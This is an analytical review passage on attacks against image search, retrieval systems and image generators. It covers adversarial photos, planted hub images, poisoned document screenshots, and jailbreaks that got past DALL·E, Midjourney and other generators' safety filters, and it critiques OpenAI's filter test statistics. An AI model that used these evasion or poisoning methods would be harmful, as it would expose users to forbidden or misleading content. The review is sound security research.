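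More recent work suggests that a baseline is still needed. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) took 16 frames from each video in a misinformation benchmark and searched for them with Google Lens. The first ten results for each frame included the source video in only 26% of cases, apparently because Google doesn't reliably index frames from the middle of a video. Counting every missing source as a successful attack would have given a 74% success rate without any attack.

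### When results go out of date

Service drift means changes that an operator makes to a live service, so a test result may no longer hold days or months later. Li and colleagues warned that drift could stop some of their altered photos from working within days, but they didn't repeat the Bing test later, so nobody knows how many stopped working or how soon.

Even if all the altered photos had stopped working, this wouldn't have shown that Bing was safe. An altered photo is made to suit the model and index at the time, and a routine update can accidentally stop it from working. The attacker could then run the same method against the updated service. To find out whether the weakness remains, testers have to make new altered photos as well as retest the old ones.

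The pictures and pages available to a search engine change too, for instance when sellers withdraw products. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification to Amplification*, searched Google for newly identified misleading images over 15 days and analysed 34,486 results. The quality of the results pages first improved and then declined, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of reliable material when a false image first appears. A tester who searched for the original photo in the first week and the altered one in the second could easily mistake a change like this for the effect of an attack.

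Drift also makes old and new studies hard to compare. Jones and Oyen contrast their 82% for Google with the 52% that Bitirim and colleagues found in 2020. Google may have improved in two years, or the difference may come from the method, since the earlier study used 25 pictures and human judges.

The Bing tests can no longer be repeated exactly. On 11 August 2025, Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs, which let outside software send searches. Microsoft's *Bing Search API* page lists Visual Search, which Li and colleagues and the product-order researchers used, among these APIs. Researchers can still upload photos to Bing's website, but this would test a newer service through a different route.

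### What a sound test would report

Suppose a tester searches for 200 photos, and the service finds a known copy of 150 of them. It still finds 144 of those 150 after harmless recompression, but only 60 after the attack. Among the 150 photos that the service could find, the attack hid 60% and recompression hid 4%, so the attack's own effect was about 56 percentage points. Reporting that 140 of the 200 altered photos returned no copy, a success rate of 70%, would overstate the attack's effect, because that count includes 50 photos that the service never found and six that recompression alone hid.

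To let others check such a figure, the report would also need to include:

- the date and time of every search, with the original, control and altered photos submitted in mixed order so that drift affects all of them equally;
- the interface, the type of account, the location and which of the service's lists the tester used;
- how the tester chose the photos, since famous buildings and advertising models have far more copies online than most pictures;
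- the number of results examined, the limit on changes to the photo and the number of queries, with failed attempts included;
- how many results vanished and how many only moved, reported separately;
- a sample of results judged by people who don't know which photo produced them.

The number of photos limits how much anyone can conclude. When Hao and colleagues' attack hid all 17 of the matches that Bing had found, the true success rate for similar photos could still have been as low as about 84%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The best-known Bing result, a 98% success rate on 1,000 photos, has a margin of error of less than one percentage point either way. A larger sample would not have shown how many of the 980 successes left the user with useless results, because people would have had to look at the pictures to judge that.

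## Harmful content in the images a service stores or retrieves

An attacker can also add a misleading item to a search service's index, and the service may then return it to an honest user who makes an ordinary request. This often requires no break-in, because marketplaces index the photos that sellers upload and web search engines index pages that anyone can publish. The attacker might want to advertise a product, spread a false claim or make the service less useful.

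Researchers have tested this mainly on search systems they built themselves from open models and public image collections. A few tests combined a commercial component, such as an embedding model sold to developers, with the researchers' own test collection. None of the studies described here attacked a live commercial search service or planted an image in the index of a major public engine such as Google or Bing. One reason may be that a live test would show misleading results to real users.

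### Why one image can match thousands of unrelated searches

In the shared embeddings that match typed words with pictures, services usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing in common. Write $g(t)$ for the embedding of a typed query, $f(c)$ for that of the correct picture and $f(p)$ for that of a planted one. The planted picture ranks higher when

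$$\cos(g(t), f(p)) > \cos(g(t), f(c)).$$

A planted picture can outrank the correct one without showing what the user asked for. It only has to be closer to the query, and correct pictures are often not very close. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) measured this in ImageBind, an open model. The average similarity between a picture and its own caption was only 0.311, because the model places pictures and texts in largely separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. The researchers then altered pictures to move their embeddings towards the texts. On average, the altered pictures were closer to captions that mostly had nothing to do with them than the captions' own pictures were, with a similarity of 0.392.

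An item that lies unusually close to many unrelated queries is called a hub. Hubs occur naturally, but altering a photo can create a much stronger one. In a laboratory collection of 5,000 photos, one altered photo ranked first for about 21,000 of 25,000 typed searches (85%), while the most intrusive natural hub ranked first for 102. Each color value in the photo changed by at most 16 on a 255-point scale, which can be visible. With half that limit, the altered photo ranked first for 63% of searches.

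The planted photo mostly affected the top result. It cut the share of searches with a correct photo in first place from 48% to 11%, but the share with one in the first ten fell only from 81% to 80%. A single planted image can therefore work as an advertisement, but pushing the correct results far down the list would take many more.

Searches that start from a photo were harder to hijack, probably because pictures already lie fairly close to one another and a planted one stands out less. In a laboratory collection of 200 bird photos, the planted image ranked first for only 5.5% of photo searches on ImageBind and in the first ten for 88%. Ten photos are a twentieth of that collection, so the 88% figure is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on an index with billions of images.

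These results also depend on the attacker having the model and a sample of users' real searches. When the researchers prepared images on other models, the images ranked first for about 76% of searches if those models included one closely related to the target, and for less than 1% otherwise. When they used the target model but replaced real searches with captions from other collections, the share of searches for which the images ranked first fell from 85% to between 5% and 36%.

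One defence compares every stored item with a set of typical searches and lowers the scores of items that match too many of them. In laboratory tests, it cut the rate at which the general-purpose hub ranked first from 85% to zero and slightly improved ordinary results. It was much less effective against images aimed at a single topic, because they match few typical searches. Images aimed at a group of related searches still ranked first for 95% of those searches. A dishonest seller would probably prefer that kind of image. The full defence requires a lot of computation for an index that changes constantly. With a version that requires less, the general-purpose hub reached the first ten results 45% of the time.

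### One planted page in a document search

Some newer systems store and search document pages as screenshots, which preserve charts and tables that text extraction can lose. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models for this task, DSE and ColPali, on a laboratory collection of about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. The researchers altered the screenshot of a page that was among the least relevant to the test searches and added it to the collection. The altered page reached the first ten results for 41.9% of searches with DSE and 26.4% with ColPali, and ranked first for 12% and 10%. The researchers had not used any of these searches to prepare it.

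Readers could see the alterations that produced these figures. That would matter to someone who wants people to read and trust the page, though perhaps not to a saboteur. Less noticeable changes worked well only when the researchers targeted a small group of searches they knew in advance.

The attack often failed in unfamiliar collections. The researchers planted one page, prepared using Wikipedia, in ten other sets of documents and counted how often it reached the first five results. With DSE, it did so for 69% and 53% of searches in two sets, but for no more than 7% in any of the other eight. Planting 100 altered pages raised the rates considerably in most sets. In a set of French analysts' documents, the rate was at most 7% on either model even with 100 pages.

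A two-stage service such as Alibaba's might be more resistant, because its second model can lower the ranking of an item that does not belong in the results. In the Wikipedia test, the planted page was among the first hundred results for 70% of searches with DSE and 52% with ColPali, so it would often have reached such a second stage. The study did not test whether that stage would have lowered the page's ranking.

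In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) tested systems that also write an answer from the pages they find, so a planted page has to both rank highly and change the answer. The tests used laboratory copies built from small open models. The table shows how often the planted page ranked highly in a collection of 1,000 pages when the researchers had full access to the models. The ranges cover three answer-writing models.

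| Search model | Page aimed at one query: ranked first | Page aimed at one query: in first five | Page aimed at all queries: ranked first | Page aimed at all queries: in first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5 of 5 attempts | 5 of 5 | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| ColPali | 2–3 of 5 | 4–5 of 5 | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 3–4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 13–19% |

The samples are small. The figures for one query come from five altered images and a single question, and those for all queries from 20 test questions. CLIP was by far the most exposed model, but an operator would have little reason to choose it, because even without an attack it ranked a correct page first for only 21% of questions, against 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. The researchers link its weakness to its wide modality gap, which the other two models have almost closed.

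Zhuang and colleagues had more success with ColPali, getting their images into the first five results for 20% of unseen searches. But they put no limit on visible changes in that test, while Shereen and colleagues limited changes to 8/255 and were also trying to control the answer.

Without access to the target models, the researchers had mixed results. Pages prepared against other models never reached the top five results. The researchers then asked two commercial models, Gemini and GPT-5, to make misleading images for one query. Gemini's images ranked first in three to five out of five attempts, and GPT-5's in one or two. But Gemini's images had little effect on the answer, even when the researchers forced the system to use them. They scored 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means that the system gave exactly the intended false answer. In the same test, images that had failed to transfer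 scored about 0.46, and GPT-5's images mostly scored between 0.63 and 0.88. When the researchers targeted five related queries at once, images from the two generators ranked first 1% of the time.

The paper's conclusion that common defences are ineffective seems too pessimistic. One defence uses a separate model to judge whether the pages and the answer fit the question. Two of the three judges tested accepted no more than about 3% of the attacked results on average. Images prepared to fool a particular judge usually got past it but not past the others, so keeping the choice of judge secret could give an operator some protection. Using five pages for each answer instead of one also stopped attacks prepared for a single page. When the researchers adapted the attack to five pages, it often worked with CLIP but hardly at all with ColPali or GME. Rewording the user's question made little difference,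 except for one query where the attack's success rate with ColPali fell from 60% to 20%.

### Tests of commercial components

Pinecone, which sells databases for storing embeddings, publishes an example application for searching by image that uses a proprietary version of CLIP. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested it with the 200 bird photos and planted images that they had prepared on an open version of CLIP. A planted image reached the first five results for 31.7% of searches and ranked first for 7.5%. If all 200 photos came up equally often, each would appear in the first five for 2.5% of searches, so the attack clearly worked on a model the researchers could not inspect. But this was a demonstration program with a tiny collection, and a customer's real service might behave quite differently.

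Another test used Titan, an embedding model that Amazon sells to developers. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) altered photos so that their embeddings moved close to that of an unrelated text. A person still sees the original subject in such a "cross-modal illusion", but the model treats the photo as if it showed something else. Titan matched 42% of 50 altered photos to the researchers' chosen label. With so few photos, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. The test involved classification rather than search. Both tasks pick the nearest embedding, so a search service built on Titan could have the same weakness, but a large index would contain many more competing items than a list of labels.

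At the prices in the paper, the attack on Titan cost only about a dollar per photo but took roughly 18,000 requests. An operator is much more likely to notice that many requests than the 33 that Li and colleagues needed on average to alter a query for Bing.

On laboratory copies of two open models, the same researchers succeeded with every photo, using changes of a similar size. Recompressing the images before the models processed them cut the success rate to 5% on one model and 27% on the other. When the researchers prepared the images to withstand recompression, the rates rose to 88% and 94%. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) reports that a newer defence, which doesn't require retraining the embedding model, substantially lowered success rates in laboratory tests.

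The most recent tests of commercial embedding models used only text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one misleading text for each of 100 known queries in a collection of about 58,000 financial documents. They tested eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, on their own index of the documents. According to the paper, the planted text reached the top five results for nearly every query on all eight models, although a further test in the paper gives a starting figure of 80% for OpenAI's model. Preparing each text cost 21 to 76 cents on the commercial models.

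Chang and colleagues also ran text searches on 11 laboratory collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. Collection size had no visible effect on the attack's success, but the attack failed more often when the genuine documents closely matched the query. If the same holds for images, a planted picture would be less likely to displace photos of a famous building than to appear in results for a query with no good match in the index.

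The study's only test with images was run in a laboratory with OpenCLIP, an open model. The researchers used 20 photos as queries to search 25,000 captions, and in the most successful version of the attack, a planted caption ranked first for all 20. The sample is small, and the planted item was again a text. The study therefore gives no evidence about planting a picture in a service that uses the OpenAI, Voyage AI or Alibaba models.

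### Generators that look things up before drawing

Planted content now matters for image generators too, because some of them search for information before they create an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April for an earlier version of its image model, describes a "thinking mode" that can use live results from the web. If a user asks for a chart of this year's rents in a city and the search finds a page with invented figures, the generator might produce a convincing chart of false numbers.

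OpenAI's checks cover all the text and images passed to the image tool. They should help against planted material that breaks the content rules, but an invented rent figure would not break them. In the card, OpenAI does not say whether the system retrieves pictures from the web as well as information, and it reports no tests with planted web pages.

Other systems combine a generator with a private store of images, such as medical scans or company documents, and return a picture based on what they retrieve from it. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Satvaty and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a user without direct access to the store could recover recognisable copies of many of its images. The systems tested were built in a laboratory, but one used a commercial generator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

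## The filters around an image generator, and what the provider reports about them

OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a new version of its image generator. The cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026) describe the checks around the generator and report how often forbidden pictures got past them. OpenAI tested both versions with adversarial prompts it wrote to produce such pictures, and between 0.8% and 1.7% of attempts ended with a violation that the checks would have let through. Much of that result is due to the filters, since 22% of the pictures that Images 2.0 made in its standard mode in the April test broke the rules before any filtering.

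### What each check has to work with

Before training an image generator, OpenAI uses classifiers to remove or at least reduce harmful material in the training data, including sexual content involving minors. This probably makes some forbidden pictures harder to produce, but it can't prevent all of them, because a generator can combine harmless things it has learned into a picture that breaks the rules.

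The first check on a request happens before the generator receives it. In April, OpenAI described this check as a set of safety classifiers, and by September it was using a language model. No image exists yet, so the check has to predict from the words what the generator would produce. A request for a battle scene could lead to a museum-style painting or to gore. Refusing every such request would block many legitimate ones, such as those for history homework, while allowing them all would leave later checks to catch the gore.

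A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all text and images sent to the image tool. Uploaded pictures became important in March 2025, when ChatGPT gained a built-in generator that could transform them, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). A photo of a colleague is harmless, and so are most requests to change someone's clothes, but together they could produce a sexual image of a real person. The September card therefore lists an analysis of the photo and request together to detect malicious edits. This check has more information than the first one, but it still has to predict what the generator will draw.

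The same safety model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Because it no longer has to predict the picture from the request, it can catch gore that came from an innocent-sounding request. But some rules depend on facts that the picture doesn't show. A convincing photo of a politician taking a bribe looks the same whether or not the event happened, and a portrait doesn't show whether the person agreed to it. Because one model checks both inputs and outputs, it may also misapply a rule in both checks.

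The last layer is a review after the fact. For biological risks, OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for misuse in past conversations, has human reviewers help with enforcement, and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. This review can connect a series of requests that each looked acceptable, which a check on a single picture can't do. But it can't recall a picture the user has already saved. Neither card gives how many accounts OpenAI reviewed or suspended.

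OpenAI runs additional checks for images of child sexual abuse. It compares images with fingerprints of known abuse images, a method similar to the perceptual hashing that some image search services use. A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on such a list, so OpenAI also runs a classifier made by Thorn, a child safety organisation, on uploaded content to find uncatalogued abuse images.

Image filters also have to check the text in a picture, which can contain dangerous biological information. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts for infographics and other pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found that in limited cases the results were accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI therefore adopted a separate biological policy for images, which the safety model applies to every input and output. For Images 2.5, OpenAI had the models answer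 existing test questions by writing their reasoning and answers inside a picture, then graded the answers. Neither version reached OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, but the company kept the stricter policy as a precaution.

OpenAI tested the April version of the biological filter on 772 images in this risk category. It reports that the filter's recall (the share of real violations it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are right) were comparable to those of its text filters, but it gives neither figure. Measuring precision requires harmless images in addition to those 772, to show how many the filter flags by mistake, and the card doesn't describe any.

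OpenAI marks pictures that pass every check with metadata identifying them as AI-generated and with an invisible watermark. It adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID for the watermark in September. These marks can help someone recognise a fake after it has spread, but they don't stop the generator from producing it.

### The April test of Images 2.0

OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts through the standard mode. An automated judge assessed each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted a violation when those judgements reached a consensus. There were 685 violations. OpenAI then worked out which of them each check would have caught, whether or not another check would have caught them too. Subtracting the published totals from one another shows how much the checks overlap:

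| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the request check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the image check caught 598 violations (87.3%) and the request check caught 529 (77.2%). The image check would have stopped all but 60 of those 529 anyway. Those 60 were 8.8% of the violations, and catching them reduced the number missed from 87 to 27.

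The two checks failed on the same pictures somewhat more often than chance would predict. The image check missed 12.7% of violations and the request check missed 22.8%. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have missed about

$$685 \times 0.127 \times 0.228 \approx 20$$

pictures, and the actual number was 27. The difference is modest, but it means that multiplying the failure rates of separate filters can make a safety stack look stronger than it is.

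The 27 missed pictures are 3.9% of the violations, which is how often the filters failed once the generator had produced something forbidden. They are also 0.9% of all the pictures, which is how often a prompt from this test set would have got a forbidden picture through to the user. OpenAI's statement that 99.1% of outputs were safe is based on this second figure, and it counts as safe the pictures that the filters would have blocked.

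The score also includes harmless pictures that the filters would have blocked by mistake, so a set of filters that refused every request would score 100%. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 2,427 harmless pictures its filters would have stopped, so the test measures protection but not how much the filters hinder users.

### Making fewer forbidden pictures

OpenAI also tested Images 2.0 in thinking mode, in which it reasons about a request before generating anything. The filters missed a much larger share of violations, 58 out of 464 (12.5%), yet 99.2% of outputs were safe. The share of forbidden pictures that would reach a user is the share the generator produces multiplied by the share the filters miss:

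$$\text{standard: } \frac{685}{3112}\times\frac{27}{685} \approx 0.87\%, \qquad \text{thinking: } \frac{464}{6944}\times\frac{58}{464} \approx 0.84\%.$$

The two modes have almost the same rate of violations after filtering. Standard mode produced a violation in 22% of attempts, and the filters caught nearly all of them. Thinking mode did so in only 6.7%, because OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture.

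The higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean the filters work less well in thinking mode. If the generator has already made the most blatant requests safe, the remaining violations are probably harder to recognise. The request check's results fit this explanation, since its catch rate fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, a much larger drop than the image check's. OpenAI doesn't report how the filters compare on violations of similar difficulty from both modes, which would test the explanation.

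The thinking-mode result is also less precise than its sample size suggests. The first run produced so few violations that OpenAI reran the same prompts to collect more. The 464 violations may therefore include several images from the same prompt, and the filters would tend to catch or miss those together.

Other services combine these approaches differently. Microsoft's service for DALL-E 3 rewrote requests before filtering them. *A Safety Report*, an outside test, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro often changes a request to produce a safer picture, while Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, relies more on blocking. When Seedream's filters failed, the pictures tended to be highly toxic. Nano Banana Pro's safe rate was 52% and Seedream's was 40%, both far below the rate OpenAI reports for its own service, though the prompts and the judge were different.

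Unlike blocking a request, changing it still gives the user a picture, though it can leave them wondering why they didn't get what they asked for. The main security drawback is that a generator trained to produce safe pictures can still be fooled, and the filters must then catch the cases it missed. In OpenAI's test, the filters let through one in eight of those cases.

### The September test of Images 2.5

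OpenAI ran the same prompts through Images 2.0 and two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare. Each prompt resulted in a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the filters would have let through. The last outcome occurred for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare, and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

| Type of prompt | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe and shown | Flare: unsafe and shown | Images 2.0: unsafe and shown |
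|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
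| Other, such as religious figures | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

In the sexual category, the low rate of unsafe pictures depends almost entirely on blocking. Sunburst produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, compared with at least 72% in every other category. If OpenAI's labels are right, the filters caught about 99.4% of Sunburst's sexual violations. If they had caught 95%, about 4.5% of the sexual prompts would have led to an unsafe picture, instead of 0.52%.

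The filters did much worse on wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent offences. They blocked 10.2% of prompts and let unsafe pictures through for another 2.86%, so they missed more than a fifth of the violations. OpenAI doesn't discuss the gap, but it may be because nudity is usually visible in a picture, while a diagram that would help someone commit a crime may look like any other diagram.

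These catch rates may be too high in every category. The table counts each blocked prompt as an unsafe picture prevented, but if OpenAI blocked a prompt before generation, there was no picture to grade, and some of those prompts might have produced harmless pictures.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown, overall or in any category. It used McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the prompts where their outcomes differed, to check whether those differences favoured one model more often than chance would explain. There were very few such prompts, so the test had little power to detect a difference. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which Images 2.0 showed four unsafe pictures, Flare two and Sunburst one. Even if Sunburst had shown none, a drop from four to zero would not have been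 significant at the usual 5% level ($p = 0.125$).

So the test doesn't establish whether Images 2.5 is safer than its predecessor or equally safe. Sunburst's overall rate is a third lower, which would be a useful improvement if a larger test confirmed it. The extremism figures are even weaker evidence, because they are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which the fall from 2.56% to zero would be a difference of one picture.

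The evidence is better that the new versions produce fewer violations in the first place. The share of prompts that led to a safe picture rose from 75.2% for Images 2.0 to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, and both increases were statistically significant. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three would have looked significant by chance if nothing had changed. Twelve were significant, but a rise in safe pictures usually comes with a fall in blocked ones, so the twelve are closer to six separate findings.

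Flare's lower overall rate seems to come entirely from producing fewer violations. Its filters missed about 6.8% of them, compared with 6.6% for Images 2.0. Sunburst's missed about 4.7%, so it may have benefited from better filtering as well.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card covering that release's safety tests and safeguards. The table's rates for Sunburst and Flare apply only to Images 2.5, not to the newer versions with the same names.

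### Why Images 2.0 scored 0.9% in April and 1.6% in September

The rate for Images 2.0 nearly doubled between the two cards. If September's test set was about as large as April's, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of that size. But the tests differ too much for the increase to show that safety declined.

The mix of prompts alone could have a large effect on the combined rate. In September, Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 2.45% of wrongdoing prompts and 0.36% of hate prompts. With the same model and filters, a test with nine hate prompts for every wrongdoing prompt would give a combined rate of about 0.6%, and one with the opposite proportions would give about 2.2%. The April card has no breakdown by category, so outsiders can't adjust for the mix. Prompts within a category may also have become harder.

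The grading may have changed too. In April, OpenAI required a consensus of ten judgements but didn't define consensus. Requiring all ten to agree would leave out many borderline violations. In the September card, OpenAI mentions automated labels but doesn't explain how it produced them or say whether Images 2.0 ran with its April filters or newer ones.

In September, about 24.7% of prompts led to a block or an unsafe picture, compared with a violation rate of 22.0% in April, and the filters missed about 6.6% of these cases, up from 3.9%. A harder set of prompts or a stricter judge could easily have caused both changes. OpenAI could settle the question by rerunning the April prompts with the same judge and the current filters.

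The September card avoids most of these problems by comparing all three models on the same prompts. The right baseline for Images 2.5 is therefore 1.64%. Comparing Sunburst's 1.09% with April's 0.9% would make the newer model look worse, although it did better in the only direct comparison.

### From test prompts to ordinary use

People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's services, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI warns in both cards that the test prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, so a 1% failure rate on them doesn't imply 40 million forbidden pictures a week. Most people ask for things like birthday cards, logos and pictures of their dogs.

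Estimating how often users see unsafe pictures in ordinary use would require the share of requests that resemble the test prompts, which the cards don't include. If that share were one in 10,000, there would be 400,000 such requests a week, and at Sunburst's rate about 4,400 would produce an unsafe picture that the user could see. If it were one in 100, about 440,000 would. Both shares are invented to show how much the estimate depends on the missing number.

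The rate per prompt can also understate what a persistent user could achieve. If each attempt independently had a 1.09% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a two in three chance of producing at least one unsafe picture. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches a request once will probably catch a similar one. Still, a test of single prompts doesn't measure how often repeated attempts succeed or how soon the account review would stop them.

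The September card adds that automated labels may be wrong and that the results apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the models and filters OpenAI tested. A fixed set is useful for comparing versions, but real attackers change their requests when a filter starts to catch them. If a provider trains its filters against the same set for long enough, its score may also improve more than its safety. Neither card says whether OpenAI kept the test prompts separate from those it used to improve the filters.

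Wrongly blocked pictures matter much more in ordinary use, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a million requests include 100 that would produce a violation. Filters that catch 96 of those but also block one in 1,000 harmless requests would stop about 1,000 harmless pictures, so only about 9% of the blocks would be correct. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains of requesting six pictures and receiving none because the system flagged the output as sexual. The developer suspects that OpenAI filters pictures more strictly for outside software than for ChatGPT users. One complaint can't establish that, and the cards don't report separate results for outside software and ChatGPT.

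OpenAI has published more about the errors of its classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which it released in November 2026 with a document that reports both precision and recall. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praise the company for this, since makers of such classifiers have rarely published any figures. They also point out a serious racial disparity. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61% of the abuse images whose subjects were tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

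Those results come from real case material and describe only that classifier, so they aren't failure rates for the image generator. They do show that an average can hide large differences between groups. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no results by the race, age or sex of the people in the pictures, so readers can't tell whether a filter that catches 96% of violations overall protects some groups much less well than others.

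## Independent tests of commercial image generators

Outside researchers have been testing commercial image generators since 2022. They can record only whether a request led to a refusal, a harmless picture, or a picture that breaks the rule they are testing. Unlike OpenAI, they can't see which check stopped a request or how many forbidden pictures the filters blocked. Some of the worst results came from people who weren't trying to get around a filter.

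### Early bypasses of DALL·E and Midjourney

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups reported getting DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney to produce forbidden images. *SneakyPrompt* (2023), by Yang, Hui and colleagues, describes a program that searches for prompts that would pass DALL·E 2's filter and still produce sexual images.

Many of these attacks worked because the filter and the generator interpreted the same request differently, so a request that passed the filter could still produce a forbidden image. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) describe a mismatch of this kind in DALL·E 3, between the language model that revised requests and the embedding that guided the picture. They also showed that outsiders could infer much of the hidden filter design of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

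The companies have since changed or replaced these versions, so the old success rates don't apply to current services. The same problem can recur wherever one model screens a request and another generates the image. OpenAI's April 2026 test showed that checking the finished image helps.

### Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5

The most detailed recent comparison is *A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), which tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 through their APIs. Nano Banana Pro scored 60.0% on standard requests and 54.0% under attack, while Seedream scored 47.9% and 19.7%. The two tests define a safe result differently, so the drop between scores is not a reliable measure of how much the attacks affected each generator.

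The standard test used 315 openly harmful requests in eight categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and pictures of public figures. A result counted as safe if the service refused or an automated judge found the picture harmless. Nano Banana Pro had 189 safe results (60.0%) and Seedream had 151 (47.9%). The remaining requests, 126 for Nano Banana Pro and 164 for Seedream, produced pictures that the judge considered harmful.

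The paper also gives lower safe rates for this test, 52% and 40%, which are the figures quoted in the previous section. The most likely reason for the difference is that the lower pair weights the eight categories equally, while the higher pair weights each request equally. Nano Banana Pro's safe rate is about 12 percentage points higher either way.

For the attack test, the researchers sent each service 600 requests prepared with two published attack methods, 100 per method for each of three categories. Each request got one attempt. A different judge, the AI model Grok 4 Fast, gave every picture a toxicity score, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as harmful. This time a safe result meant a harmless picture, and refusals were a separate category. The headline scores use the worse result of the two methods in each category. For both harmful and harmless pictures, that was always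 the result of the stronger method, shown here:

| Category (100 requests each) | Nano Banana Pro: refused | Nano Banana Pro: harmful | Nano Banana Pro: harmless | Seedream 4.5: refused | Seedream 4.5: harmful | Seedream 4.5: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2% | 25% | 73% | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Violence and gore | 10% | 25% | 65% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Hate | 43% | 33% | 24% | 11% | 84% | 5% |
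| Average | 18.3% | 27.7% | 54.0% | 42.0% | 38.3% | 19.7% |

Seedream scored only 19.7% partly because it refused many requests. If refusals counted as safe, as they did in the standard test, Nano Banana Pro would score 72.3% and Seedream 61.7%. Both would have scored higher under attack than on plain requests.

Comparing the standard test with the attack test doesn't show what the attacks added, or that they made these services safer, because the tests used different judges and covered different categories. Only the standard test included disturbing pictures, for example, where more than 76% of requests led to an unsafe result.

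Seedream's overall result also depends heavily on hateful images, which made up 84 of the 115 harmful pictures it produced under the stronger attack. For nudity, it produced about half as many harmful pictures as Nano Banana Pro. The difference between the two for violence was small enough to be chance. An operator choosing between them for a children's art app might reasonably reach a different conclusion from one worried about racist propaganda.

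Ma and colleagues write that Nano Banana Pro consistently refused requests for hate symbols and racially charged imagery. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which the model refused 43% of hate requests under the stronger attack and produced harmful pictures for 33%. It may have consistently refused requests for the most recognisable symbols but been much less consistent with other hateful content.

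The weaker method rarely worked on Nano Banana Pro, which produced harmful pictures for 2% to 4% of requests, depending on the category. Seedream produced them for 4% to 23%. So the choice of method can change the result for the same service roughly tenfold. Even the stronger method's results may understate what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers used requests prepared in advance and didn't adjust them after refusals.

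A third test used requests based on China's rules for generative AI. Another AI model judged the pictures, and people reviewed the borderline cases. Nano Banana Pro produced unsafe pictures for 28.0% of these requests and Seedream for 32.5%, a much smaller gap than in the attack test. Both did badly on privacy and intellectual property, where the picture alone often doesn't show whether it is allowed.

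The judges applied the researchers' categories rather than Google's or ByteDance's own rules, which may permit some disturbing pictures. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of requests that broke the companies' rules.

### Requests for false election pictures

Requests for election pictures are a useful test because several groups have made them over several years, often in ordinary language. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published *Fake Image Factories*, a report on its tests of Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. Its researchers wrote 40 requests about the US presidential candidates and voting fraud, trying each one plainly first and then rewording it.

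The image generators tested by the Center for Countering Digital Hate produced election disinformation in 41% of runs. Midjourney had the highest rate, 65% (26 of 40 runs), even though its guidelines prohibited pictures intended to influence an election. The Center also found pictures in Midjourney's public database that could support election disinformation, so people outside the study were already making them.

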